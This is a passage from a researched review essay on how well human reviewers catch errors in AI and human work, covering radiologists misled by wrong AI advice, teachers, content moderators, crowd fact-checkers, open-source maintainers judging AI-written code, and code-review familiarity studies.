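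In the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why it matters, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. Pesapane also advises radiologists to form their own reading before they look at the AI's. The Milan experiment only weakly supports this advice. Readers who saw the AI's category after making their own assessment switched to the wrong answer in 33.9% of the altered cases, compared with 36.1% when they saw the AI's category first, though the two rates measure slightly different things.

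Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, studied radiologists earlier in their careers. They compared ten residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth who had all completed a training placement in breast imaging. They didn't test the same residents before and after the placement, so we can't separate its effect from that of the extra years.

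The residents read 15 written cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The researchers made two versions of each case, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and randomly assigned which version each resident saw. This design improves on the first mammography experiment because each case was equally hard in both versions. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and in 45.3% when it was misleading. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

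These results don't show that a training placement protects against wrong AI advice better than 15 years of reading mammograms. The misleading estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sensible ones, which makes them fairly easy to spot. More importantly, the residents read descriptions of the images, whereas a radiologist in practice first has to see that a mass has fuzzy edges. Someone who knows what an irregular mass with fuzzy edges usually means can overrule the AI from the description alone.

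### How records and displays change the harm

For *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had the same radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they received what they believed were AI results. The researchers had made these up, and 12 of them were wrong.

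In one session the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that nobody would save it. In the last session the result again stayed on file, and the display also showed a box around any area the AI flagged as abnormal. The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | False alarms when the AI result was "abnormal" |
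|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong results caused most of the errors, but the record and the display affected how many. The radiologists raised more false alarms when the result stayed on file than when they expected it to be deleted. They also missed more cancers, although that difference could easily be due to chance. They missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, which is puzzling because no box appeared on the X-rays showing those cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort that the radiologists could spend on the images without one. Practice is another possible explanation, since the box session always came last.

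These results come from five radiologists, after the researchers excluded a sixth who had guessed the purpose of the experiment. Each read four missed-cancer cases and eight false-alarm cases, so the effect of keeping the AI result on file amounts to about one reading in 20 and two in 40, respectively. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, because a radiologist who overruled an AI result will have to explain why if the patient later sues, and the result will be in the file. Two readers in the aneurysm experiment similarly said that the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

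Veterans face that legal risk as much as beginners do. If an organisation assigns its most experienced people to check an AI but exposes them to possible liability every time they disagree with it, it may lose some of the benefit of their experience.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

The radiologists in that experiment saw the same X-rays and the same AI results whether or not the results stayed on file. The announcement about record-keeping therefore probably changed what they were prepared to do about an error rather than their ability to see it. Catching an error involves at least two steps, noticing that something is wrong and acting on it, and a person can notice an error without acting on it.

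Some early-stage residents in Ankara seem to have classified a case correctly and then chosen the next step implied by the AI's misleading estimate. Misleading estimates lowered their accuracy in categorizing the findings by about 19 percentage points and their accuracy in choosing the next step by 32. The residents apparently had some doubts about these estimates, since they gave them a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the sensible ones.

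An experiment with schoolteachers made the error almost impossible to overlook. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, the exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8. For others, it had one and deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI. Each teacher then gave a mark.

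When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no reliable difference.

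The remaining error is at least as striking as the main result, the label effect. The original mark was three points off, and although the teachers knew which answers were correct, their own marks were still off by between 1.4 and 1.9 points on average, whoever had supposedly given the original mark. No group marked the exercise without seeing the 5, so we can't say how much of this error comes from the 5 and how much from teachers who mark by other rules. Some teachers commented that they take a pupil's learning difficulties or family circumstances into account.

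The teachers had about 20 years' experience on average, and the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with experience. This is consistent with the radiology results if experience protects people mainly by helping them see that advice is wrong. In that case, experience shouldn't make much difference when a list has already shown them the advice is wrong. It may do little to make people more willing to overrule the advice.

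*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured separately whether people noticed an AI's errors and whether they corrected them. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos alone on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale and counted 26 of these as valid planted errors.

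If disagreement counts as a catch, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half that of the invented reviewers A and B. They caught 29% of the errors two points off and 55% of those four points off. Yet they changed their own scores about as often when the AI's score was a planted error (21%) as when it was correct (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a faulty output without changing their rating.

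This isn't necessarily a failure. A rater who gave a video 4 for pacing, saw the AI's planted 1, disagreed with it and kept her 4 has noticed the error and responded correctly. Of the changes that raters made in response to planted errors, only 17% moved their scores towards the false one. That is around 11 of 312 ratings. The Greek teachers, by contrast, started from the wrong mark and had to move away from it.

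These experiments do not establish that reviewers should always commit to their own answer first. The Milan radiologists did that in half of the altered cases and still gave way a third of the time. The video raters may have held firm because the researchers had told them to verify rather than copy, or because the scores had no consequences.

The study provides little evidence about domain experience because its raters were experts only in a loose sense. All 12 accepted a biology video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, an error the AI judge caught. One rater admitted not knowing enough to judge. The researchers also left out planted errors that only a subject specialist could have recognized.

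Ordinary monitoring often has no separate human score to fall back on. The AI's discharge summary goes into the file unless somebody changes it, so a reviewer's doubts help only if they lead to a correction. Anyone measuring reviewers on a real system should therefore count the errors they correct as well as those they notice. If reviewers notice many more errors than they correct, they may need more authority or less reason to fear using it, and hiring more experienced people is unlikely to help much.

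### Domain experience without continuity

In all four medical experiments that compared people by experience or training, the most experienced followed wrong advice less often than the least experienced. Researchers can't randomly assign experience, and people who stay in radiology for 15 years may have been better readers from the start. A hospital choosing who should check an AI still has good reason to prefer experienced readers, but these results give it no reason to keep the same reader on the same patients.

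The researchers removed continuity on purpose. They waited a month or more between readings so that people would forget the cases, whereas a reviewer with continuity is useful partly because she remembers them. The chest X-rays came without patient history, the Swedish radiologists had no earlier mammograms to compare, and the aneurysm readers learned a patient's age only if they asked. These are sensible precautions in an experiment about AI advice. But a radiologist who has read the same woman's mammograms for six years may remember that a spot the AI now marks as suspicious has never changed, or she may repeat a mistake she made in the first year. These experiments could not have detected either effect.

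The contextual information these experiments left out does seem to matter. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists performed better on average when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, while the AI's predictions brought no average improvement. This supports giving reviewers the patient's history, but it supports keeping the same reviewer only if she knows something that isn't in the file, because a new reviewer can read the file too.

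The readers also had little time to learn how the AI tended to fail. Both the first mammography experiment and the aneurysm experiment began with a handful of examples in which the AI was right, so readers could learn from them only to trust it. The British readers knew mammograms well but had limited experience with AI, as Hall notes. After two years with the same software, they might have learned which cancers it misses, but they might also have become complacent, particularly if nobody told them about the misses. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that people used to an AI that performs well may overlook a change after a software update, and recommends that hospitals regularly test the AI on a separate set of cases. Pesapane suggests writing a line about every disagreement with the AI, which after a year would show where it fails in that department. A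 successor could also read those notes.

General instruction about AI doesn't seem to substitute for such knowledge. Sánchez reports that wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

The error rates, much higher than in daily use, are another reason for caution. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test cases in two of the mammography experiments and on half the scans in the aneurysm experiment. Reviewers have little chance to become habituated in a few sessions full of mistakes, so these experiments may make veterans look more alert than they would be after a few years of using the AI at work.

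A screening programme could adapt the design to test whether continuity helps. It would randomly assign each returning woman's mammogram either to the radiologist who read her previous one or to an equally experienced colleague. Either reader would get the same file and the same AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. If the radiologists who had read the earlier mammograms rejected more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the good ones, their advantage would have to come from something they remembered that wasn't in the file.

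## Insiders and outsiders judging the same posts, texts and code

The radiologists in those experiments knew their field but not the patients. To see what case familiarity adds, researchers can have people who know a particular community or codebase judge the same material as capable people who don't. These judgments are mostly harder to check than mammogram readings, because a biopsy can show whether a woman had cancer, but no laboratory test can settle whether a post is a threat or whether a piece of code is good enough. When an insider objects to something an outsider accepts, the insider may have caught an error or may be applying a local standard that nobody told the outsider about. If the only problem is the unstated standard, the organisation can write it down and keep the outsider as a reviewer.

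### Hand signs and a card from prison

For *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had a pair of insiders and a pair of outsiders label 1,851 tweets with pictures, posted by people in the online network of a young Chicago gang member. A local violence-prevention organisation chose the insiders, an outreach worker and a community member who knew the area's language and gangs. The outsiders were two graduate students in social work. The researchers had trained the students by teaching them about local gang rivalries, having them follow 20 of the users for a week and correcting their labels on 100 practice posts.

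Everyone marked whether each tweet expressed aggression, loss or substance use. The students saw aggression in 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets, and the insiders in 13.4% and 20.3%. The two groups disagreed about aggression on 19.0% of the tweets, and in about 95% of those cases the insiders saw aggression and the students didn't. They disagreed about substance use on only 6.2% of the tweets.

Interviews with the insiders revealed some of what the students had missed. "Throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows allegiance to the gang, while "throwing down" the same sign insults it. The students hadn't connected hand gestures with aggression, and the two groups disagreed on about 42% of the 572 tweets that showed a hand gesture. One insider recognized a handmade card in a tweet's picture as the kind people make in prison and send home, and so labeled the tweet as loss.

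A student who doesn't know whether the card came from prison is missing a fact. But the groups probably also differed in how hostile they thought a post must be to count as aggressive, which is a matter of judgment. Patton and colleagues suggest that insiders flag more because a missed threat could get someone they know killed, whereas the students may have held back for fear of reinforcing stereotypes about young Black people. The researchers also deliberately gave the insiders no definition of aggression, since they wanted to learn how the community understood it. Nobody checked what happened after each tweet, so 19% is a rate of disagreement, and we can't work out anyone's hit rate or d′ from it.

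Even so, a lower threshold can't explain all the differences between the groups, because the insiders didn't flag more of everything. When a picture showed a joint and the groups disagreed about substance use, the students were nearly always the ones who flagged it. The insiders seem to have known which signs meant something locally.

They disagreed with each other, though, about aggression on 13.4% of all the tweets and almost 29% of those with a hand gesture. They also admitted to sometimes picking the wrong label by accident, perhaps because they worked so fast. An organisation that hires one person from the community and treats her labels as the truth will therefore adopt her mistakes and her personal threshold.

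Hiring more students would hardly have helped because, as Patton and colleagues point out, extra outsiders would probably have overlooked the hand signs too. The outsiders' misses on those tweets would have been almost perfectly correlated. It would be cheaper to send the insiders only the posts that need them. With labels from only 50 tweets, a simple statistical model could use a picture's contents to predict, far better than chance, where the two groups would disagree.

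### Remembering what a phrase did last time

Volunteer moderators of online groups know the group's own history, which is closer to reviewer continuity than the Chicago insiders' knowledge of a neighborhood. For *Collective Intelligence Online* (2026), Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues observed 13 online communities and interviewed 26 moderators and 13 members. In a popular Reddit forum, a long-standing user wrote "snitches get stitches" during a heated discussion. The phrase didn't clearly break the platform's rules, and the user didn't mean to start violence. But a senior moderator removed it, knowing from experience that the phrase had set off fights before.

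A newcomer with the same rules would probably have let the phrase stand. We can't tell whether that would have been a mistake, because the moderator removed it before anyone could see whether a fight would follow. A moderator who removes posts on such hunches rarely finds out which of them were harmless, much like a reviewer who never hears what happened to the work she approved.

Outsiders who don't know a group's local practice can also be too strict. All 13 communities had places or times where moderators relaxed the written rules. A UFO discussion group banned personal attacks, but it kept a channel where members could insult each other for hours, as long as they avoided racist slurs and bullying. An outside reviewer or AI system working from the published rules would flag many posts there that the group itself considered acceptable. One extra line in the rules would prevent most of these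 errors.

Some of what an insider seems to know from memory is also available in records. When a member of a forum about gender wrote "I'm a real woman" in a long personal story, she could have been describing herself or taking a jab at trans women. The moderator looked at her profile, found that she was active in anti-trans forums and removed the comment. Anyone with access to the profile could have done the same in ten minutes. The history of the phrase "snitches get stitches" in that forum was harder to look up, and a long-serving moderator's advantage probably comes mostly from that sort of knowledge.

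### Insiders without time or authority

Paid moderators often lack both the local knowledge and the time to judge posts well. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a report for the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The researchers interviewed moderators, company staff and users over 18 months and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

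Companies tended to treat speakers of a language as insiders everywhere it is spoken. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf, in a dialect she knew less well, and Kenyans did most of the moderation for Tanzania. Quechua varies so much by region that a handful of moderators can't know all of it. Interviewees blamed these assignments for many mistakes.

Some of the distinctions moderators had to make depended only on local policy. TikTok let people in Kenya post about khat, a plant people chew as a stimulant, but required moderators to remove the same content when it came from Tanzania. Moderators couldn't work this out from the video, however well they knew the culture. They had to remember the rule, and they admitted that they often forgot which rule applied to which region. An on-screen note giving the country and its rule would probably help more here than years of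 experience.

In Quechua the problem was the reverse. Moderators worked from rules that the company had translated from English into Spanish. The abusive terms had no Spanish equivalent, so no written rule covered them and harmful posts stayed up. The moderators understood the abuse but had little power to change the policy, so the company's rules kept it from using the local knowledge it was paying for. Like the radiologists and teachers who noticed an AI's mistake and let it stand, the moderators saw errors that they could not correct.

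Moderators also told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves roughly 30 to 40 seconds for each, which is too short to read through someone's posting history. Under such a quota an insider can use only what she recognizes at once, so she will do little better than an outsider on anything that needs looking up. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. They agreed that good moderation should be consistent and sensitive to context, and blamed companies' failure to achieve this partly on exploitative labor practices and the pressure of moderating for the whole world.

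Working conditions could plausibly harm judgment in other ways too. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) worked with a moderators' union to survey 81 current and former data workers, nearly all of them content moderators. Of the 63 who answered the question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 52 feared reprisals if they spoke up. A moderator who is afraid to speak up is unlikely to tell her manager that a rule makes no sense in her language.

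The survey suggests that short contracts don't rule out continuity. Fifteen of 63 workers had contracts of less than three months and seven had none, yet 20 of the 55 who answered a question about renewals had renewed at least three times. One company, Sama, accounted for nearly all of the shortest contracts and nearly all of the frequent renewals, so some people on very short contracts may have stayed long enough to build up experience, though without being sure of keeping the job.

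The union circulated the questionnaire and most respondents were out of work, so they may have been unhappier than moderators in general. More importantly, neither this survey nor the four-language comparison counted errors. The Tanzanian forum JamiiForums matches moderators to content from their own linguistic and national background, and its users seemed more satisfied than those of the large platforms. But it has only three million users, and their satisfaction doesn't show that the moderators' decisions were accurate.

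### When a crowd comes close to the professionals

Local knowledge doesn't always matter this much, and for some work, hiring strangers by the task does surprisingly well. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, studied 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected, many because they might be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening, spending about 36 seconds on each.

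All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category, such as true or misleading, only 49% of the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. The researchers also averaged the ratings of small groups of lay people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. When groups of eight could see who had published the article, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not reliably lower than the 0.62 between fact-checkers. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66.

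This comparison flatters the crowd a little. The average of three fact-checkers is steadier than the opinion of any one of them, so it is easier to agree with. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agree with one another, the correlation between the fourth's ratings and the average of the three would be

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3) ≈ 0.72.

Against that benchmark, the crowd of 22 falls just short of a professional. That is still impressive for people who hadn't read the articles, and ten ratings cost only about 90 cents.

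Allen and colleagues stress that single participants often misjudged headlines. Some people are too trusting and others too suspicious, and averaging their ratings cancels out much of this error. Using only the half of the participants who knew more about politics didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the crowd size needed to agree with the fact-checkers as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

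Averaging ratings can't cancel a mistake that every rater makes. A thousand people who don't know what a downward hand sign means can all confidently misread it. The American raters had the advantage of judging American news after living among its subjects for years, so in that sense they were not really outsiders. Allen and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other countries, and that the majority in a crowd could rate falsehoods about a minority as true.

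Crowds also did better where the experts found the answer clear. Shown one true article and one that wasn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher about 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous about the articles, and about 75% of the time if they hadn't. A company could therefore let a crowd sort the bulk of its articles and pay professionals to research those with middling scores. (Averaging is the wrong tool for red-teaming by a crowd, where one person's discovery counts even if everyone else misses it.)

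### Hotels in Dubai and the pronoun "they"

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had a much worse experience with crowdworkers in *Real-World Summarization*. The travel company trivago uses a language model to write short highlights from hotel descriptions, and the researchers hired 124 people to mark errors in them. Each person received eight real examples and two attention checks with glaring mistakes. One check promised guests at a hotel in Dubai a view across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed, although they had good approval ratings and would earn a bonus of more than half their base pay for passing.

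Experts at the company then examined 60 of the passages that workers had marked as wrong and found no error in 32 of them, more than half. The researchers didn't do a similar count of the real errors workers missed, so we don't know what share of real errors the workers caught.

Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that the disagreement arose because workers marked a fact as invented when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. The problem was worse with long descriptions. Anyone willing to look could have corrected these mistakes without knowing the travel business. Part of the disagreement could also have come from house rules, since highlights are supposed to be flattering and the company doesn't count a phrase like "a local gem" as an error even if nothing in the description supports it.

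The experts' knowledge of the business mattered more for deciding which errors were important. Of the 28 real errors, they expected 13 to bother hardly anyone, 13 to draw complaints and two to lead to demands for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation. An outsider can tell that a highlight contradicts the description, but will find it harder to predict how an angry guest will respond.

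The contrast with fact-checking is partly due to the number of judges. Crowds are better suited to a short question answered by many people than to a long search done by two. Only two workers marked each hotel highlight, so there was little to average. In an older set of hotel highlights, 30 people judged each one and only had to say which type of error it contained, if any. Around 20 of every 30 passed a single attention check, and the researchers considered the share of those people who saw an error to be informative enough to use.

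Recruiting people by their declared expertise doesn't necessarily bring in experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), Hartmann asked people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to nobody in particular or to one specific person. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in "English language" on the recruitment platform got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Hartmann suspects that the platform's label was too vague to pick out people who had studied linguistics. Seven local students with good results in linguistics classes got 80.8% right, even though English was their second language, but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

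Here too, numbers helped. The students and self-declared experts averaged about 70% individually, but their majority vote was right on 86.2% of the comments. Pooling their answers gained more than choosing people by their own description of their skills. (The best language model in the experiment, Kimi K3, did better still with 94.5%, and a single human beat it with 95.7%.)

Hartmann also found that some of the "errors" came from the instructions. Annotators were supposed to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many seem to have reasoned that a statement about everyone is general and chosen that category instead. Hartmann thought they had a point and revised the categories for future work. Accepting their answers raised the average of the better human annotators by only about one percentage point, so the unclear standard explains little of the gap between good and bad annotators here.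 But a reviewer who applied the rules mechanically would not have exposed the problem.

### Code that passes the tests and fails the maintainer

For code, the insider's standard is whether the people who maintain a project would accept a change. In March 2026, researchers published a study in which four active maintainers of three open-source projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. These were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from such projects and uses automatic tests to check whether an AI has solved them. Nearly all had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether an AI or a person had written the code, though they may sometimes have guessed.

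Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which is a warning against treating insiders' judgments as fully reliable. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. Most of the rejected human changes were close calls. The maintainers rated around 85% of all the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

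To allow for this, the researchers divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's contributions, the corrected figure was 34/68, or 50%. Even after this correction, the models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Maintainers rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers never accept bad contributions. Suppose half of a model's contributions are acceptable, and maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and none of the bad. They then accept 34% overall, and dividing by 68% gives the right answer, 50%. If they also accept 10% of the bad ones, they accept 39% overall, and the corrected figure rises to 57%. Inconsistent maintainers can therefore make an AI look better than it is, even after the correction.

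The maintainers' stated reasons for rejecting contributions included both errors and house style. Some contributions didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, which are errors by anyone's standard. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which an outsider could learn from a good style guide. Fussiness over finishing touches doesn't explain the gap, because it was about as large when the researchers counted every contribution that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way there.

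The study compared maintainers with automatic tests but had no outside reviewers, so it can't show whether a good programmer who had never seen scikit-learn would have found the same faults. One could test this by giving the same contributions to three groups: the maintainers, equally skilled outsiders, and equally skilled outsiders with the project's conventions and a sample of old review comments. Catching the faults that the third group found would not require an insider. If only the maintainers noticed that a change would break something elsewhere, that would be evidence that they know things about the code that are hard to write down.

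Maintainers who saw several solutions to the same problem in successive rounds became neither stricter nor more lenient. But a few rounds are weak evidence of how familiarity might affect reviewers' judgments over months of returning to the same code.

The figure of one half is also out of date. The agents in the study used models ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025). Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and try again. The agents were also already improving at what maintainers complained about, since the step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly brought better code quality.

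### Knowing how a model writes

When people try to tell AI-written text from human writing, the right answer doesn't depend on a local standard, because the researchers know who or what wrote each text. Most people do this badly. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. Training helps only slightly. In an experiment with GPT-3, an early model, cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised accuracy to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Knowing the field doesn't seem to help. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), academics who review papers on human–computer interaction were not significantly better than chance at identifying AI-written abstracts.

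The five freelancers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, all frequent users of language models, did far better, although they received no training or feedback on which articles they had got wrong. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

Daily chatbot use can supply the feedback that Kahneman and Klein's conditions require for this skill. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day sees thousands of examples and always knows that the model wrote them. But she isn't told which facts are wrong, and a wrong date looks just like a right one until somebody checks it. Daily use may therefore teach people a model's style much faster than it teaches them where the model goes wrong, so a manager shouldn't assume that someone who can spot the style can also spot the errors.

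The freelancers' explanations show that those with little experience took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users had learned which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced freelancers also expected human writers to have better grammar, although people make more grammatical mistakes than the models do.

Such knowledge can go out of date when a new model appears. During the study, OpenAI released a new kind of model, o1-pro. Four of the five frequent users continued to do well, but the fifth, who had caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in earlier rounds, caught only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none when the researchers had the model disguise its style. This person had relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author. The false-alarm rate stayed close to zero throughout, so tracking false alarms alone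 would not have revealed the decline.

The group's majority vote still caught 97% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and all of the disguised ones, because the other members paid attention to different things. An organisation with several people who know a model well, rather than a single specialist, can compare their decisions after each update. A reviewer who suddenly disagrees with the rest may be relying on a cue that no longer works.

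Russell and colleagues also tried to pass on the experts' knowledge by turning their explanations into a written guide for language models doing the same task. With the guide, GPT-4o's hit rate on o1-pro articles rose from 57% to 80%, but it still caught almost none of the disguised ones. Another model, o1, did worse with the guide, falling from 40% to 13%. The experts had evidently put some of their knowledge into words, but not enough for a reader who had only the guide. But a language model is unlike a new colleague, so a more informative test would be to give the guide to people who rarely use chatbots and see how many of the disguised articles they catch.

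## Records of reviewers who return to the same code or patient

Software companies and hospitals record who reviewed what, and when. Researchers can use these records to follow reviewers through months or years of ordinary work and see what changes when someone returns to the same file or patient. This is closer to reviewer continuity than any of the experiments described so far, but the reviewers who returned were not chosen at random. Most of the records also date from before AI wrote much code or read many scans, so the mistakes in them are mainly human ones.

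### The first few visits to a file

Developers at Microsoft send proposed program changes to colleagues, who comment on particular lines of code. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied nearly 1.5 million of these comments from five large projects, including Bing and Office.

The researchers asked seven developers to rate the usefulness of comments on their own code. The developers valued comments that pointed out a bug or an overlooked case, and gave some credit for small points of style. They saw no use in praise, false alarms or questions asked only to understand the code. The researchers then sorted 844 more comments by hand and trained software to classify the rest. The software relied mainly on whether the code's author had later changed the code within one line of the comment. Five developers who checked the results agreed with 91 of the 105 comments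 classified as useful.

Of the comments from reviewers seeing a file for the first time, 32% to 37% were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% from those who had reviewed the file before. The share of useful comments rose until about the fifth review and then levelled off. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a short paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, also from Microsoft, gives an average of 33% for a reviewer with no earlier exposure to that part of the code and about 67% by the third review.

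Other kinds of experience made less difference. In Bing, 71% of comments were useful when the reviewer had edited the file before and 60% when she hadn't, but in the email server Exchange the figures were 63% and 62%. Reviewers who had edited a file ten times did no better than those who had edited it once. New employees improved during their first year and hardly at all after that. These results support letting a reviewer return to the same code a few times, but not keeping her there for ten years. In those first few visits, she probably learns the project conventions that maintainers cited when they rejected AI-written code.

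The share of comments that are useful tells us how many of a reviewer's flags are real errors, not the hit rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a change contains ten faults. A newcomer writes twelve comments, four of which point out real faults, and a veteran writes three, two of which do. The newcomer scores 33% and the veteran 67%, but the newcomer has found twice as many faults. If long familiarity makes reviewers overlook faults, this measure can't show it, because nobody counted the faults they missed.

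The definition of usefulness also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In the invented invoice example, the contractor asked why the program skipped a password check. Because his comment was a question about code that had been there for years, it would probably have counted as useless unless the author fixed the gap at once.

Code authors may also act on a comment because of who wrote it. Czerwonka and colleagues note that people's standing in a team influences the outcome of a review, so a familiar reviewer's comments could lead to more changes without being any better. They also report that only about 15% of comments point to a possible defect, while at least half concern how easy the code is to maintain. Much of the improvement may therefore have been in advice about structure and naming. If teams stopped inviting reviewers whose first comments were poor, those who came back would also look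 better even if nobody had learned anything.

### An open-source project where file experience made no difference

In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) came to a different conclusion. Bosu also led the Microsoft study. Two researchers read each of 2,500 randomly chosen comments from Nova, the most active project in a large open-source community. A comment scored zero if the code's author neither accepted it nor acted on it. Otherwise its score, up to five, depended on its type, such as a logic error or a point about documentation, and on how highly developers in the community had rated two examples of that type.

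The number of times a reviewer had reviewed the file before had no significant link with the score. The sample was large enough to show a big effect if there had been one. Ten times as many earlier reviews of a file would change the score by an estimated −0.05 to +0.09 points, whereas a jump from 33% to 67% useful comments should have raised the average by more than a point.

Reviewers who often reviewed the same author's work scored slightly lower. Turzo and Bosu suggest that such pairs know each other's strengths and stop looking closely at what the author does well, and they recommend rotating reviewers where possible. The evidence for this advice is weak. A pair with 100 shared reviews would score only 0.04 points lower than a pair with ten. The model included 15 factors, and even if none had a real effect, at least one would give a result this strong more than a third of the time.

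If the effect were real, it would matter for AI review, because someone who checks one AI system's code all year is about as regular a reviewer as an author can have. But a reviewer who stops checking a colleague's strong points may be right about those strengths, while an AI's strengths can change with its next update.

The conflict over file experience probably comes more from how the studies made their comparisons than from differences between their reviewers. The Microsoft researchers compared raw percentages, and a reviewer on her fifth visit to a file is likely to know more about the whole project too. Turzo and Bosu estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, and found that reviewers who had written more code for the project made somewhat more useful comments. Some of the apparent benefit of knowing a file at Microsoft may therefore come from knowing the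 project.

The settings also differed. Reviewers in the open-source community can volunteer for a review, so they can skip files they don't understand, while a Microsoft employee asked by a colleague for a review may feel obliged to write something. The Microsoft developers dismissed questions, but the open-source developers rated them above some comments that pointed out errors in logic. That rating reflects the scoring as much as the developers' view of questions, since comments about naming also scored slightly higher than comments about logic errors. A reviewer who catches logic errors would therefore score no higher on this scale than one who tidies up names, although one who points out missing or faulty functions would score about half a point more.

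Neither study counted the bugs that reviewers missed. Turzo and Bosu describe research at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which Kononenko and colleagues examined such bugs and found fewer when the reviewer had more experience with the project. Missed bugs are the more relevant outcome for anyone choosing a reviewer. This finding again concerns experience with the whole project, not with a single file.

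### Findings that radiologists missed twice

Hospitals keep old scans, so researchers can look directly for missed errors by rechecking the scans once the diagnosis is known. Kim and Mansfield (2014) did this for delayed diagnoses in *Fool me twice*. According to AuntMinnie's news report on the research, *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, they collected 656 cases from 2002 to 2010 in which radiologists had initially missed a diagnosis. In 196 of these cases, or 30%, radiologists missed it again at a later examination. Of these repeated misses, 118 were on X-rays, 46 on CT scans and 17 on MRI scans.

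Radiologists may miss an abnormality twice because it is hard for anyone to see, not because the first miss caused the second. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites research in which the average reader missed 30% of visible lesions on bowel X-rays, and other research in which radiologists had overlooked 19% of lung cancers on chest X-rays. A reader with no earlier report might therefore have missed many of the 196 too. But the collection couldn't include findings that radiologists missed at every examination, so the true share of repeated misses may be higher than 30%.

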